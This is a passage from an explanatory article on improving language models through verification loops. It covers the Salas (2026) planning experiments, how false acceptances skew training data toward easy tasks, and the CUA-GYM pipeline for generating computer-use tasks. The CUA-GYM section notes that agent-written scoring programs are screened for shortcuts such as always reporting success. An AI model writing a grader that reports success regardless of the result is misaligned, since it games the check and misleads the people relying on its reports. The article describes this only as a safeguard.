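The combined system scored 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one above the gold-medal threshold. Four of its submitted proofs came from round 1 and earned 22 points, while the other two came from round 2 and earned eight, including full marks on one problem. Without refinement, the system would have needed seven points from its first-round proofs of those two problems to reach gold.

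### Fine-tuning on accepted plans

Training on accepted outputs worked much better on narrow planning tasks than on competition programming. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, had Qwen3-14B repair workflow plans that broke rules about tools, order and timing. The prompt contained the rules, a faulty plan and the checks that plan had failed. With up to 32 attempts per case, the model produced accepted plans for 16 of 32 cases, ten on the first attempt and six after at least one rejection.

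The diagnostic stayed the same throughout each case, so the six later successes came from further sampling rather than from feedback on the rejected attempts. A version that updated the diagnostic after every rejection also solved 16 cases, with slightly fewer attempts.

Salas fine-tuned the model on those 16 plans and tested it on 48 new cases, with one response per case. Repairs rose from 10 to 21. Training on 16 ready-made correct plans gave 23 repairs, so training on the model's own accepted outputs worked about as well in this small test.

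These prompts still contained a faulty plan and its failed checks, so the rise shows better repair, not better planning without feedback. Another of Salas's experiments gives clearer evidence of improved first attempts. Qwen3-14B wrote plans for rearranging blocks with its reasoning mode on, and a plan checker accepted plans for 24 of 32 cases. Salas then trained the same model to produce the accepted plans with reasoning off.

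On 80 new cases, with no failed plan or diagnostic in the prompt, training raised the number solved on the first attempt from 1 to 57. With reasoning turned on, the untrained model solved 30. Models from eight more training runs with different random seeds each solved between 45 and 70. Nine of the untrained model's plans had the wrong format, so learning the format can explain at most nine of the 56 additional successes.

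But the new cases were very similar to the training cases, with five or six blocks in each. When Salas applied a model trained on one family of workflow tasks to another family, repairs rose from 28 to 47 of 160, but they fell from 10 to 6 of 40 for one type of fault and stayed at zero for another.

Fine-tuning can also raise first-attempt success without increasing the number of cases the model can solve in many attempts. On one set of 32 workflow cases, first-attempt repairs rose from 3 to 10, but the trained and untrained models each solved 14 within 32 attempts. On the cases that neither solved, the average number of different plans fell from 13.7 to 5.1. On other sets, however, training also increased the number solved within 32 attempts.

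### What gets into the training data

Accepted outputs come disproportionately from easy tasks. In the earlier example with 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 impossible tasks, 82% of the outputs that a perfect verifier accepts after one attempt come from easy tasks, and 69% after four. Retries therefore make the training data more balanced. With the verifier that accepts 10% of wrong outputs, however, the data after four attempts looks like this:

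| Tasks | Correct examples | Wrong examples | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 48.7 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 30 medium | 20.5 | 4.8 | 19% |
| 20 impossible | 0 | 6.9 | 100% |

The training data is worst for the hardest tasks, where the model most needs good examples. False acceptances also do more damage than in a loop with a frozen model, where each one affects a single task. A model trained on wrongly accepted outputs may repeat their mistakes on every similar task, and the verifier that missed those mistakes once will probably miss them again.

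Choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty can reduce the bias toward easy tasks. For reinforcement learning, Moshkov and colleagues kept problems that the model solved in one, two or three of four attempts. The training algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem that the model always or never solves. With a perfect verifier, this rule would keep about 29 easy tasks, 23 medium ones and no impossible ones from the example. A verifier that makes mistakes would still let in some impossible tasks.

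Salas measured the effect of wrong examples by building three training sets from the same 24 block-planning cases. The set chosen by the plan checker contained 24 valid plans, the set chosen by the model itself contained 20, and the set chosen only by format contained 15. In the first training run, models trained on these sets solved 64%, 43% and 34% of 160 new cases. Over eight more runs they averaged 39%, 36% and 27%, but the results varied too much to show that either of the other sets was reliably worse than the checker's. The nine wrong plans in the format-based set probably do harm, but eight runs were too few to establish it.

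*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also used a loop, but to create the training tasks themselves, for agents that operate computer programs. A generator agent writes scripts that set up the starting state and the correct finished state. A reviewer agent, which can't see those scripts, writes a program that scores the result. The loop accepts the task if both scripts run, the starting state scores 0, the finished state scores 1, and the scoring program contains no forbidden shortcut, such as always reporting success.

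If any condition fails, the reviewer's feedback goes back to the generator. The system discards a task after five unsuccessful rounds. Wang and colleagues found that most of the discarded tasks were ambiguous or impossible, so revising the scripts further wouldn't have helped.

Tasks that passed the loop had to pass two more filters to enter the final dataset. A vote among several models removed about 3,100, mostly for faulty scoring or unclear instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the rest, and this stage removed another 1,278 that seemed impossible or too easy. The two filters rejected about 12% of what the loop had accepted and left 32,112 tasks. Removing tasks that Claude can't solve gets rid of impossible ones, but also hard ones that a better model could learn from.

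Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3.5 models on about a third of these tasks, after a warm-up on successful runs by Claude. On OSWorld-Verified, a separate set of computer tasks, success rose from 54.5% to 62.1% for the smaller model and from 62.2% to 72.6% for the larger one. The smaller model scored only about 53% after the warm-up, so its gain came from reinforcement learning rather than imitating Claude. On WebArena, whose websites were not in the training data, the gains were only 3.7 and 2.0 points. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on tasks from a one-round version of the loop, so it is unclear how much the reviewer's feedback contributed.
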